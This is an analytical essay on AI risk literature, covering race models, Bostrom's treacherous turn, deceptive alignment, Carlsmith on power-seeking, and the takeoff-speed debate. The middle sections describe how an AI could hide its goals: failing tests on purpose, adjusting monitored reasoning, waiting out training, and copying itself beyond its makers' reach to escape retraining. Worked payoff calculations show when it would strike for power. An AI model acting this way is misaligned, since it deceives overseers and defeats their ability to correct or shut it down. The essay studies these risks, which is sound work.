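Competition between AI developers is now associated mainly with the slow-multipolar scenario, but it appeared earlier in this literature as part of the winner-take-all scenario. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and Bostrom returned to the idea in chapter 14, in "A risk-race to the bottom".

Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, the result is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

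Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has safety level *s*, and its capability exceeds the second team's by *d*.

- To overtake, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then also below *s* − *d*.
- If it stays behind, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
- Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as *s* is no higher than *d*/*e*. This is the most safety the leader can afford, up to the maximum of 1.

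With a capability gap of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. If *e* is 0.25, the risk is 20 per cent. The three authors found that more teams, more enmity and, to their surprise, better information about everyone's capabilities can each increase the danger.

The model assumes both many competitors before the first AI and one winner afterwards. It has a single winner because the first AI is assumed to be powerful enough to make finishing first all-important, and the length of the takeoff doesn't appear in the model. Later race models kept the prize for finishing first but changed some of the results. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, cites work in which an actor that learns it is far behind may give up and "cede the prize", which lowers the risk.

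### The multipolar chapter

Chapter 11 covers what happens if no project gets a decisive advantage. Bostrom started with wages, comparing human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars had made most of their labour worthless. If machines can do all human work more cheaply, people may have only capital or charity to live on. Like Hanson, Bostrom expected owners to copy digital workers until the workers' income fell to roughly the cost of running them. He also considered whether such workers would enjoy their lives, and whether competition might eventually leave a highly complex economy with nobody conscious in it.

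The danger in this chapter comes mostly from competition rather than from an AI hiding its goals, and it would remain even if every machine did what its owner wanted.

Bostrom thought that a multipolar outcome might not last, and he described three ways a singleton could form later. After a first transition to an economy of emulations, a second and faster transition to artificial intelligence might follow and give somebody a decisive lead. Groups of copied minds with identical goals might grow larger than any human organisation, since they would have fewer internal conflicts. Or the existing powers might unite by treaty. Sebastian Hagen, a participant in the reading group, thought that a single AI was extremely likely to gain a decisive advantage eventually, even if it didn't do so during the takeoff. Whether an outcome is unipolar therefore depends partly on when it is assessed. A slow takeoff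 could produce several powers at first and one power a century later, even if all four premises about the original race were false.

### Why one scenario stuck

Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and that he had placed each "possibly" and "might" deliberately. He expected the book to be seriously misleading in places, though less so than the alternatives. Brundage called the book "highly tentative and caveated" and complained that journalists were misrepresenting it.

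Bostrom's conclusion covered moderate takeoffs, which can last for years, as well as fast ones. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* directs most of its arguments against a narrower claim that it attributes to him, that AI could go from clearly below human level to obviously above it in days or hours. Several of its objections, such as the time that experiments and construction take, have much less force against a takeoff of three years.

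The book's structure probably encouraged this reading. Chapter 11 takes up 26 of about 260 pages. In the preface, Bostrom summarised the main subject as an intelligence explosion, the powers of a superintelligence and the choices of an agent that "attains a decisive advantage", and added that humanity would probably get only one chance. In the first chapter, he compared AI progress to a train that would likely "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. The chapters on takeover and control, including the one that introduces the treacherous turn, mostly discuss a single AI. Bostrom also had a practical reason to dwell on such cases, suggesting that activists who want the greatest impact might plan for scenarios in which governments and other large players aren't paying attention. Like Yudkowsky's weighting of the extreme case in 2001, this is a reason to write about a scenario more often than its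 probability alone would justify.

*Book review* said it was unclear how much of the material on control depended on a winner-take-all outcome. It asked for more on whether people could influence a world of many AIs, and on how humans might bargain for a place in it. Christiano replied in the comments that he thought a singleton was not very likely, but that most of the problems Bostrom discussed would remain relevant in a world with many AIs.

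## Hidden intentions: how the treacherous turn was tied to a decisive lead

Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* is titled "Is the default outcome doom?" In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) breaks the chapter's argument into three premises. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage because it is first. It could have almost any final goal, since being intelligent wouldn't make it kind. And whatever its goal, it would probably want resources, including ones that people depend on.

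Bostrom introduced the treacherous turn as an objection to testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. An AI with goals its makers would reject has the same reason to behave well in the tests as an AI with good goals, because release would help either one achieve its goals. Before discussing hidden aims, Bostrom's chapter had already assumed that one AI might gain a world-dominating lead.

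In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the chapter, Bostrom introduces the turn with a story in which AI spreads over years and decades into trains, cars, factories and weapons. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Some people call for regulation and others for smarter systems. The smarter systems do have fewer accidents, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then a research team tests a general AI in a sandbox, raises its intelligence gradually, sees only good behaviour and lets it out.

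In this story, people have plenty of time and many accidents to learn from, but they wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer. The accidents come from poor judgement, which more intelligence fixes. The last AI has excellent judgement, but its goals differ from people's goals.

### Three words in the definition

In Bostrom's full definition, the AI that cooperated while it was weak eventually "strikes, forms a singleton", and begins to reshape the world to suit its final values. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) quotes this full version in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*. The excerpt leaves out "forms a singleton", and the definition still makes sense without those words.

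Suppose an AI cooperates for years and then seizes one country's banks and power stations, while other countries' AIs remain outside its control. This fits the shorter definition but not the longer one, because nobody rules the world afterwards. In the book, a treacherous turn therefore involves both concealment and a single winner by definition. The LessWrong wiki page *Treacherous Turn* omits the singleton, but its AI still waits until it is "strong enough to be unstoppable".

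Bostrom also warned against reading the idea too narrowly and gave two variants. In one, the AI doesn't mind being switched off because it expects the programmers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it trust the next design more. In this case, one AI deceives people and a later one strikes.

In the other variant, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal hasn't changed, and until that moment it had nothing to hide. If it can't yet overpower everyone, it keeps the new idea to itself until it can. This resembles Yudkowsky's AI that fills space with smiley faces, except that Bostrom's AI may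 deliberately hide its plan for a time.

### Five premises

The version in which an AI behaves well at first and attacks later requires five premises, each of which can be checked separately against the other assumptions in the fast-unipolar scenario.

| Premise | Does it need a fast takeoff? | Does it need a single AI? | Does it need a decisive lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI has goals that people would reject | No | No | No |
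| It sees that showing them would bring correction | No | No | No, and an AI that already had such a lead wouldn't fear correction |
| It can pass as cooperative | No, but a slow takeoff gives people more chances to catch it | No, but other AIs might expose it | No |
| It gains by waiting | No, so long as its position improves with time | No, but rivals make waiting more costly | No, though the hope of one is a reason to wait |
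| It acts once it is strong enough | No | No | Only if "strong enough" means almost certain to win |

Takeoff speed matters most for the third premise. Suppose people have a constant 5 per cent chance each month of noticing that an AI is pretending. The AI would then have about an 86 per cent chance of going unnoticed through a three-month takeoff, 29 per cent through a two-year takeoff and 0.2 per cent through a ten-year takeoff. But if the AI gets better at pretending faster than people get better at detecting it, a long takeoff may be hardly more likely to expose it than a short one.

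The fourth premise is weaker when there are rivals. An AI whose maker is far ahead can wait without losing its place. If another laboratory is about to release a stronger system, the AI may do better to act now, even with poor odds, than to wait and find that another AI has taken the position it wanted. A large lead therefore makes patient concealment easier, but an AI without one can still hide its goals for as long as doing so is useful.

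### How strong is strong enough?

Bostrom expected an unfriendly AI to reveal itself only when human opposition had become ineffectual. A small calculation shows what this assumes.

Suppose an AI rates a successful grab for power at 100, continued obedience at 10 and a failed attempt at 0. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 100*p* on average. Attempting beats obeying once *p* is greater than 0.1, so the AI would accept nine chances in ten of failure. With other values the general rule is:

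threshold = (obedience − failure) / (success − failure)

The AI does not need to be nearly certain of success. If it is fairly content with obedience and rates it at 60, it needs a 60 per cent chance. If it rates obedience at 10 and failure at −80, it needs a 50 per cent chance.

The calculation so far gives the AI only two options, acting now and obeying forever, but it may also wait and act later. Suppose its chance of success is 30 per cent today and would be 90 per cent in a year, but people may discover and retrain it in the meantime, which it counts as failure. If the risk of discovery is one half, waiting gives it a 45 per cent chance of success, so it waits. It would act at once only if the risk of discovery were above two thirds.

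A year later, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and one more year would raise it to 95 per cent. Waiting is now better only if the risk of discovery during that year is below about 5 per cent. Otherwise the AI strikes, despite a one-in-ten chance of failure. If waiting carried no risk, the AI would keep waiting while its chances rose and strike only when victory was practically certain.

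Whether an AI would delay its treacherous turn until it had a decisive lead depends on how safe it is to wait. An AI that expects to be found out, retrained or replaced has a reason to act before it is powerful enough to dominate the world. It might also need only control of its own computers to achieve its goals. Kaj Sotala later described kinds of advantage that fall short of world domination but could still lead to catastrophe.

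### Would a clumsy AI give itself away?

Goertzel, who led the open-source AI project OpenCog, thought nobody could rule out a treacherous turn in principle, but he saw no reason to expect one. He complained that Bostrom went from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. He suggested experiments with AIs below human level to learn under what conditions agents turn on their makers, and whether the quality of the relationship between agent and maker matters.

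He developed a more specific objection in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). His "Value Learning Thesis" concerns an AI that grows from below human level to human level under these conditions:

- People teach it some variety of human values, with reasonable consistency, through real dealings with them.
- It has little computing power beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

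Goertzel argued that such an AI would very likely end up really having those values, because having them is easier than faking them. Lies quickly get complicated, and people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt it.

Goertzel objects to the third premise, that an AI can pass as cooperative. He argues that an AI with bad values would first have to fake good ones while it still had few resources and was not very clever, and that it would make mistakes people could see. *Treacherous Turn* reports that this scenario is sometimes called the "sordid stumble".

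The essay also discusses an argument by Richard Loosemore. He thought it would be very odd if an AI that could stack blocks, turn off lights and discuss the scansion of a sonnet, all as asked, understood "maximize human happiness" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip. A system that misread instructions so badly, he argued, would have written a sonnet when asked to stack blocks, and nobody would have thought it intelligent. Goertzel admitted that he didn't fully follow Loosemore's reasoning, but he shared the intuition.

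Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy partly answers Loosemore, because the AI doesn't misunderstand anyone. In every early test, its best available plan is to please the sponsor in the ordinary way, so it passes without deception. Testers would see no stumble until the AI had thought of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain, and by then it might be clever enough to hide the idea.

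Goertzel's claim about the difficulty of lying is also open to doubt. An AI has to work out what people value whether it sincerely serves them or only fakes good values. Faking also requires a goal of its own and a rule for when to pursue it, but this extra burden may be small, especially if the goal is simple. *Treacherous Turn* adds that many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, while few reward it for having exactly human goals. Goertzel called his theses vaguely stated and only very weakly justified, and allowed that the first might hold for some designs but not others.

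His objection does give a reason to connect concealment with speed. An AI may go through a period in which it already has unwanted goals but can't yet hide them well. If this period lasts three years, many people will run into clumsy deceptions, but if it lasts an afternoon, probably nobody will be looking. This doesn't connect concealment with the number of AIs, because fifty laboratories could all pass through the period in one afternoon, or a single laboratory could take three years over it.

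### What good behaviour proves

Danaher worried about how Bostrom treated evidence, and compared him with sceptical theists, religious philosophers who respond to the problem of evil. Critics of religion argue that some suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that human minds are too limited to judge what purposes God might have. Danaher argued that Bostrom similarly won't let anyone treat an AI's apparent safety as evidence that it is safe, because a superintelligence could be following a longer-term plan than people can understand.

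An AI might also hide its abilities. Danaher quotes Bostrom, who imagines an AI that deliberately fails some of the harder tests to avoid causing alarm before it can win a decisive strategic advantage. If programmers monitor its thinking, a smart enough AI might adjust that too. Danaher concluded that such an AI could already exist, and that Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing Watson might have become highly intelligent and be waiting to act.

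He thought this led in one of two directions:

- The conclusion is absurd, so people should drop or revise the idea of a treacherous turn. Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't prove there will be one tomorrow, and everyone sensibly carries on as before.
- Bostrom is right to take such possibilities seriously, in which case he isn't worried enough. People should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn.

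Danaher left the choice between them open.

The dilemma is less sharp if good behaviour can count as weak or strong evidence, depending on how likely a badly motivated AI would be to behave the same way. Suppose a safe AI always passes a certain kind of test, a dangerous one passes half the time, and the two were equally likely at the start. After it passes ten such tests with independent results, the AI is about a thousand times more likely to be safe than dangerous. If a dangerous AI would also pass every time, the odds stay the same however many tests it passes.

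The first case is much closer to the truth for the systems Danaher named. There was no sign that Watson could plan anything, so its good behaviour was fair evidence of what it would do on the next question. Such evidence loses its value only when AIs can recognise a test and plan around it. Bostrom used the term "the conception of deception" for the point at which an AI first realises it should deceive people. He thought observers might briefly be able to catch the AI then, before it covered its tracks. Whether they could would depend on how long they had and whether they knew what to look for.

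In a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, which he thought tended to underlie arguments of this kind. In that scenario, the world changes little until one project produces a single, very capable general AI. If AI instead improves gradually, people should meet weaker versions of the same problems first and be able to work on them before the stakes are so high.

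Garfinkel also doubted that engineers would first produce great intelligence and then find out what goal it had, because they develop a system's abilities and goals together. For example, a household robot rewarded only for removing dust would ruin a carpet or throw out the post long before it was clever enough to deceive anyone. Its makers wouldn't sell it, let alone make it a thousand times smarter, until they had found a better way to tell it what they wanted. The fact that most *possible* intelligent systems would have harmful goals also doesn't mean that the ones engineers build probably will, because engineers don't choose designs at random.

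These criticisms weaken the first and third premises, and the argument from early warning depends on gradual progress. But they work only if the early failures resemble the late one. In Bostrom's story, people have decades of gradual progress and fix each of the many failures they see. This doesn't help them, because none of the failures involves an AI that plans to deceive. Engineers who correct the robot until it stops throwing out the post may have taught it to care about the post, but they may also have taught it what its owners check.

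### Concealment without a takeoff

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, turned this last possibility into an argument about machine learning. Engineers train a modern AI instead of writing its goals by hand. The training process scores the system's behaviour and adjusts its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Hubinger and his colleagues asked what happens if the trained system itself makes plans to reach a goal, and they called such a system a mesa-optimizer. Its goal could differ from the one scored in training, much as evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who use contraception.

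The training process sees only behaviour. A system that wants high scores and a system that wants something else, but expects low scores to lead to changes in its goal, may behave identically. The paper calls the second case deceptive alignment, and gives three conditions for it:

1. The system cares about what happens beyond the present round of training, after its internal numbers have been adjusted.
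2. It understands that a training process is selecting it, and has some idea of what the process rewards.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end at some point, either because training stops or because of something it does itself.

Suppose a system wants to collect red blocks and its trainers reward green ones. It has 1,000 rounds of training left, after which it will do the job a million times unsupervised. If it takes a red block now, it gets one red block, and training soon turns it into a system that collects green ones. If it takes green blocks for 1,000 rounds, it keeps its goal and can take up to a million red ones later. It would prefer the second plan even if it weren't very patient.

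These conditions cover Bostrom's first four premises but almost none of the scenario around them. They don't specify takeoff speed or the number of AIs. A thousand systems in a thousand firms could each be deceptively aligned during a takeoff that lasts thirty years, a possibility that some later failure stories with many AIs take up. Under the third condition, the AI also waits for the threat of modification to end, rather than until it is "strong enough to win", and that threat may end simply when the engineers stop training.

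If engineers can always retrain a system that misbehaves, the threat of retraining continues after release, and a system that understands this has to keep hiding its intentions until it can prevent it. The argument therefore still requires the system to gain power, but only over its own future. Copying itself to a computer its makers don't know about might be enough.

The paper shows how training could reward concealment but presents no trained system that concealed its goals. It also leaves open how likely training is to produce a planning system with a long-range goal. If training usually produces systems that pursue only their current task, the first condition fails, and those systems have no long-range goal to conceal.

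### When one AI can easily win

In a 2025 essay from his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?", Carlsmith looked back at why the classic arguments had treated an AI's decision to seize power as an easy one. Writers often point out that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith, who said he had been too vague about this in his own earlier work, noted that this gives an AI a reason to seek power, but not necessarily a sufficient one. Whether it is sufficient also depends on what else the AI could do and how it would judge each option.

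Carlsmith's example is an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking the payment system. She gives herself a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she gets about $10 million, but has to leave her old life and go on the run. In Carlsmith's terms, her decision depends on her ambition (how much she wants the money in those circumstances), satisfaction (how content she is in her job), failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught) and inhibition (how much she dislikes lying and stealing).

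The calculation with 100, 10 and 0 leaves out inhibition. Suppose the AI objects to the means required, and this lowers the value of success from 100 to 40. The AI then needs a 25 per cent chance of success, instead of 10 per cent, for an attempt to be worthwhile. If its objection were strong enough, even certain success would not justify an attempt.

Suppose that one AI can take over the world very easily and in many ways. Carlsmith noted that this is somewhat stronger than Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The AI's aversion to failure stops mattering, because it will hardly ever fail. Its inhibitions matter much less, because there will probably be a route it doesn't object to. Its choice then depends on whether it would rather have the world than not. If it rates obedience at 10 and failure at 0, it will take over as long as it rates success above 10, while at even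 odds it would need to rate success above 20.

Carlsmith thought this was plausibly why the classic discussion had neglected the details of an AI's incentives. That discussion mostly assumed a single, overwhelmingly powerful AI, for which those details hardly matter. Without that assumption, anyone predicting a takeover has to show that the AI's chances of success, fears and scruples together favour attempting one.

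He found it "disturbingly plausible" that, if takeoff is fast, the first superintelligent agent would have such power. But he doubted this was obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already be working in the same laboratory, strengthening its security and watching the new system, and rival projects would also be advancing. The simplified argument also works for several AIs if they can easily take over together, or if each can easily escape human control and together they leave people with no power.

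Carlsmith used the term "global vulnerability conditions" for the wider class of situations in which people keep control only because their restrictions on AIs work, because the AIs choose not to seek power, or because of some mix of the two. He thought these conditions were much harder to avoid than a single AI with a decisive lead. His hope of preventing one AI from gaining such a lead depended largely on the work of other powerful AIs, and those might decide to join it or pursue their own goals.

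## Continuous takeoff in 2018: the case against a jump

Garfinkel's criticism of the "brain in a box" scenario relied on weaker AIs arriving before the dangerous one. The best-known case for expecting that order is Christiano's essay "Takeoff Speeds", published on 24 February 2018. Grace (2018) announced a survey of the opposing arguments the same day, in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, and remarked that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. Her research project, AI Impacts, published the survey on its website as *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human breadth).

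### Two doublings

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff therefore includes growth of about 19 per cent a year, the rate at which output doubles in four years. That is about six times today's rate of roughly 3 per cent, at which output doubles in about 23 years.

One early reader concluded that Christiano's claim was true by definition, because if output doubles in a single year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year. To avoid this, the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval starts. If growth runs at 10, 18, 26 and 35 per cent in successive years and then reaches 100 per cent, output grows by a factor of about 2.2 over the first four years, so the takeoff is slow. If growth runs at 3, 3, 5 and 15 per cent before it reaches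 100, output rises by only 28 per cent over those four years, so the takeoff is fast.

Christiano said that slower takeoff means *faster* progress. Two people might agree that vastly superhuman AI will arrive in 2040 but disagree about takeoff speed. The one who expects a fast takeoff thinks 2038 will look much like 2018. The one who expects a slow takeoff thinks weaker AI will already have transformed the economy by 2038, and so predicts more change sooner. This comparison requires both people to assume the same arrival date, which Yudkowsky refused to do when he and Christiano discussed the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

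A commenter complained that "slow takeoff" made him think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades or centuries, whereas Christiano had in mind a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* later compared this kind of continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it.

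Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, checked whether the world economy had ever broken Christiano's pattern on a longer timescale, by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The best candidate is the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, when world output doubled after probably not doubling in the previous 24,000 years, though the records are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the previous 1,200, but Kokotajlo didn't count this case because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then fallen. If he is right about agriculture, its arrival was a fast takeoff in this proportional sense, even though it took thousands of years.

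### The slightly worse version

Christiano's main argument has two premises:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since worse versions are easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.

The most powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning had a great track record for other technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

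In one reader's summary, developers want AI to be as useful as possible, but they have to balance, for example, how general a system is against how fast it runs. The best available combinations should improve gradually, so no single system should suddenly be far better than all the others. Christiano accepted this summary and added that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that intelligence is messy and has many parts, were irrelevant to the conclusion and distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

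The first premise is hard to deny, but a precursor can be close to the final system in design and still be nearly useless. Suppose an AI can do nine of the ten steps needed to design a new drug. It is worth a great deal if people can do the tenth, but it may be worth almost nothing if the tenth requires understanding the other nine in a way no human can. Christiano recognised this disagreement. He thought that weaker systems would already have changed the world radically, and that his opponents believed something made weak AI much less useful.

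### Chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument for a fast takeoff was the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, a short time in evolution, yet only humans build power stations. If a modest change to an ape's brain made that much difference, a modest change to an AI might too. In that case, a chimpanzee-like AI would have little economic use, and its slightly improved successor would surprise everyone.

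He replied that evolution selected animals for surviving and reproducing, not for doing science. It wouldn't make chimpanzees better at science just because that would eventually help their descendants. Human technology was almost a side effect of abilities that were individually useful for other reasons. AI developers will work directly on making AI useful, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee would look nothing like a real one. He thought that such an AI, if introduced into the world of 2018, would almost certainly be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

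AI Impacts gave a similar answer and added that humans may owe their success to groups sharing innovations through language, rather than to individuals being much cleverer. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about what a better individual mind can do.

A commenter then asked about two humans instead of two species. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was roughly ordinary in size, but he was far better at inventing technology than an average person. Christiano conceded that his reply was a bit weaker here, since evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. From half-marathon times, he estimated that the gap between an average person and von Neumann might be like making a car 50 per cent faster. Successive 50 per cent improvements in the land speed record turned out to be much closer together than he had expected. Scaled to the faster pace of computing, the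 comparison gave perhaps 0.8 years to go from ordinary to von Neumann. Christiano wrote that "now that the analogy appears to undermine my point", it no longer seemed a very good one.

In "Continuing the takeoffs debate" (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo revisited the chimpanzee question and separately examined the two claims on which Christiano's reply depends. The first is that human abilities would have risen much less abruptly if evolution had selected for them all along. The second is that AI developers, unlike evolution, will keep looking for whatever makes their systems more capable.

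Either claim could fail. Some abilities may be useless until several parts are in place, so even steady selection would produce a jump when the last part arrives. And developers can only improve what they can measure. If they train systems to score well on separate tasks, they may overlook a simple change that would make a system better at nearly everything. A defender of Christiano can reply that thousands of people are looking for such changes and would earn a fortune by finding one, so an easy one shouldn't stay undiscovered for long. But that follows only if the change would look promising before anyone tried it at full scale.

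Ngo updated only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He called the arguments speculative and noted that Christiano's continuous takeoff was already much faster than any mainstream forecast.

### Missing ingredients and thresholds

Another argument for a jump is that general intelligence depends on some ingredient nobody has found yet. Christiano mostly responded by asking why anyone should think so. A commenter offered a possible mechanism from computer science. Researchers sometimes solve a problem with a method whose number of steps grows needlessly fast as the problem gets larger, until someone finds a better one. For example, a crude way of sorting a million items takes about a trillion steps, while a good one takes about twenty million, or 50,000 times fewer. If the last obstacle to a self-improving AI were of this kind, a single discovery could remove it.

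Christiano asked for a historical example of such a leap with significant economic impact, and said even one would make him more sympathetic. The commenter could offer only a case from his own unpublished research, which he doubted would ever be commercially viable. He thought these leaps were rare on problems many people cared about, because somebody had usually already found a nearly optimal method.

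A related argument is that an AI becomes suddenly powerful when it can learn almost anything given enough time. Christiano thought AI would cross this threshold long before it transformed the world. A slow and clumsy system might in principle learn anything and still be a poor substitute for an engineer.

He made the same argument about self-improvement. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is excellent at it, and will improve itself more slowly. One reader accepted that there might be no jump but still thought self-improvement should change the shape of the curve.

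A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose AIs do part of AI research almost instantly, so only the part left to people takes time. Research then goes twice as fast when AIs do half the work, five times as fast at 80 per cent and ten times as fast at 90 per cent. A slightly worse AI comes before each new one, as Christiano expected, but going from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the speed of research.

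### Eleven arguments for a jump

AI Impacts defined a discontinuity as an advance well above what people would have predicted from past progress, and measured its size in years. An invention that produced as much improvement as the previous trend would have produced in thirty years was roughly a thirty-year discontinuity. Its researchers had verified only about five advances worth more than ten years, so they considered one unlikely for any given technology. They then reviewed eleven reasons why AGI might be an exception and found none convincing, "but not decisively so".

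One of the eleven arguments is that developers who have one AGI can easily copy it and suddenly have millions. But this is true of all software. A new audio player can quickly spread to millions of computers, and this changes little because those computers already have a slightly worse player. Copying can therefore make an existing jump bigger, but it is hard to see how it could create one. This reply relies on Christiano's premise, since it assumes that slightly worse AIs are already running on the computers.

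Another argument for a jump is that smooth technical progress can produce a sudden change in value. Boats might improve a little each year until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts answered with an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets travelled at 500 metres per second, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be much better but also much more expensive, so there might be no jump in value for money. This requires manufacturers to foresee the benefit. AI Impacts called the argument theoretical and said it didn't know how well supported it was.

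AI Impacts did not count an intelligence explosion as strictly discontinuous, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look like a discontinuity to us. To the argument that such an explosion would cause very fast growth, it countered that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate the world. It said it would reconsider if quantitative models suggested otherwise.

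Grace wasn't confident about these conclusions. She wrote that she was probably missing things, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff a substantial probability.

### Ten jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts had been collecting examples of past discontinuities for several years, and had greatly extended the collection by April 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes the method. The researchers looked for inventions that seemed abrupt, chose measures on which those inventions might have caused a jump, and compared each new record with the earlier trend. For example, if a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, a 95-year discontinuity.

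The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which were equal to at least a hundred years. Many of the 88 came from trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence. The researchers called a discontinuity robust only if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Fourteen of the discontinuities of at least a hundred years were robust, and they came from ten events.

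| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years of past progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
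| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Neither of the two AI trends contained a discontinuity of even ten years' progress. One trend was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition, where AlexNet, a neural network, won a major competition in 2012. AlexNet's result could be compared with only two earlier years of the competition.

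Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. The researchers chose trends that they expected to be discontinuous, so this share is closer to an upper bound than an estimate for ordinary technologies. The size of each discontinuity also depends on a judgement about the earlier trend. Grace (2020) noted in *Discontinuous progress in history* that naval ships had been growing along a curve that accelerated towards infinite size in the late 1860s. If the *Great Eastern* is measured against that curve, its discontinuity shrinks from 400 years of progress to about 11 or 13.

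The transatlantic flight supports the argument about boats and islands better than the 2018 survey suggested. Aeroplanes had gradually become faster and able to fly farther since 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners, so the record jumped. Someone who watched the trends in speed and range might have predicted this. An AI that gets steadily better at every part of a job, but can't do the whole job until it is reliable enough, could cause a similar jump.

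Nuclear weapons are a problem for the argument that investment smooths out jumps. Grace pointed out that people seem to have realized such weapons were possible only after a huge effort to build them was already well worthwhile. There was therefore no long period in which smaller investments could gradually use up the advantage. But it isn't clear that the first nuclear weapons gave more explosive power for the money, so the jump may have been smaller in economic terms than in physical ones.

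### Is world output the right measure?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued against using economic growth to measure AI timelines and takeoff speeds. He thought what matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a bad outcome from AI. That point could come well before or well after growth accelerates, and he thought it would probably come before.

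Kokotajlo took 1700 as the date when someone watching world output could first have said that it seemed to be growing explosively, and he argued that the point of no return had already passed by then. As a modern equivalent, he imagined American output doubling in fifteen years and then again in seven. The observer would accept that a new era of growth had begun only at the end of the seven-year doubling. A commenter objected that growth had already been high by historical standards before 1700, and Kokotajlo replied that the commenter's figures measured population while his own measured output.

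Output statistics can also fail to show a large change in AI's abilities. Suppose people always consume equal amounts of two kinds of goods that cost the same, and AI makes only the first kind cheaper. If its price falls to a tenth, the same money buys about 1.8 times as much of both. If it falls to a ten-thousandth, the same money buys about twice as much. The AI in the second case is a thousand times better at its job, but output is only about 10 per cent higher. New technology may even reduce measured output at first, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit from it.

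Christiano's essay offers a partial reply. He used growth as "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages", so he allowed that it could be imperfect. If a slightly weaker AI is profitable, people will probably sell it before a stronger one can seize power, and the sales will add to economic output. This argument fails if regulators keep the weaker system out of the economy, or if its makers use it only in their own laboratory.

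As of October 2026, world output has not doubled in a four-year or one-year period. Neither side predicted a doubling before AI became very powerful, so Christiano's test can't yet be used to distinguish the two views, and its result may come too late to be of much use.

### Winners and warning

Christiano defined slow takeoff and made his main argument for it without specifying how many actors would hold power afterwards. A single company could produce all the extra output that doubles the economy, so a slow takeoff need not have many winners. He linked a fast takeoff to a single winner when describing the view he opposed, in which "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage."

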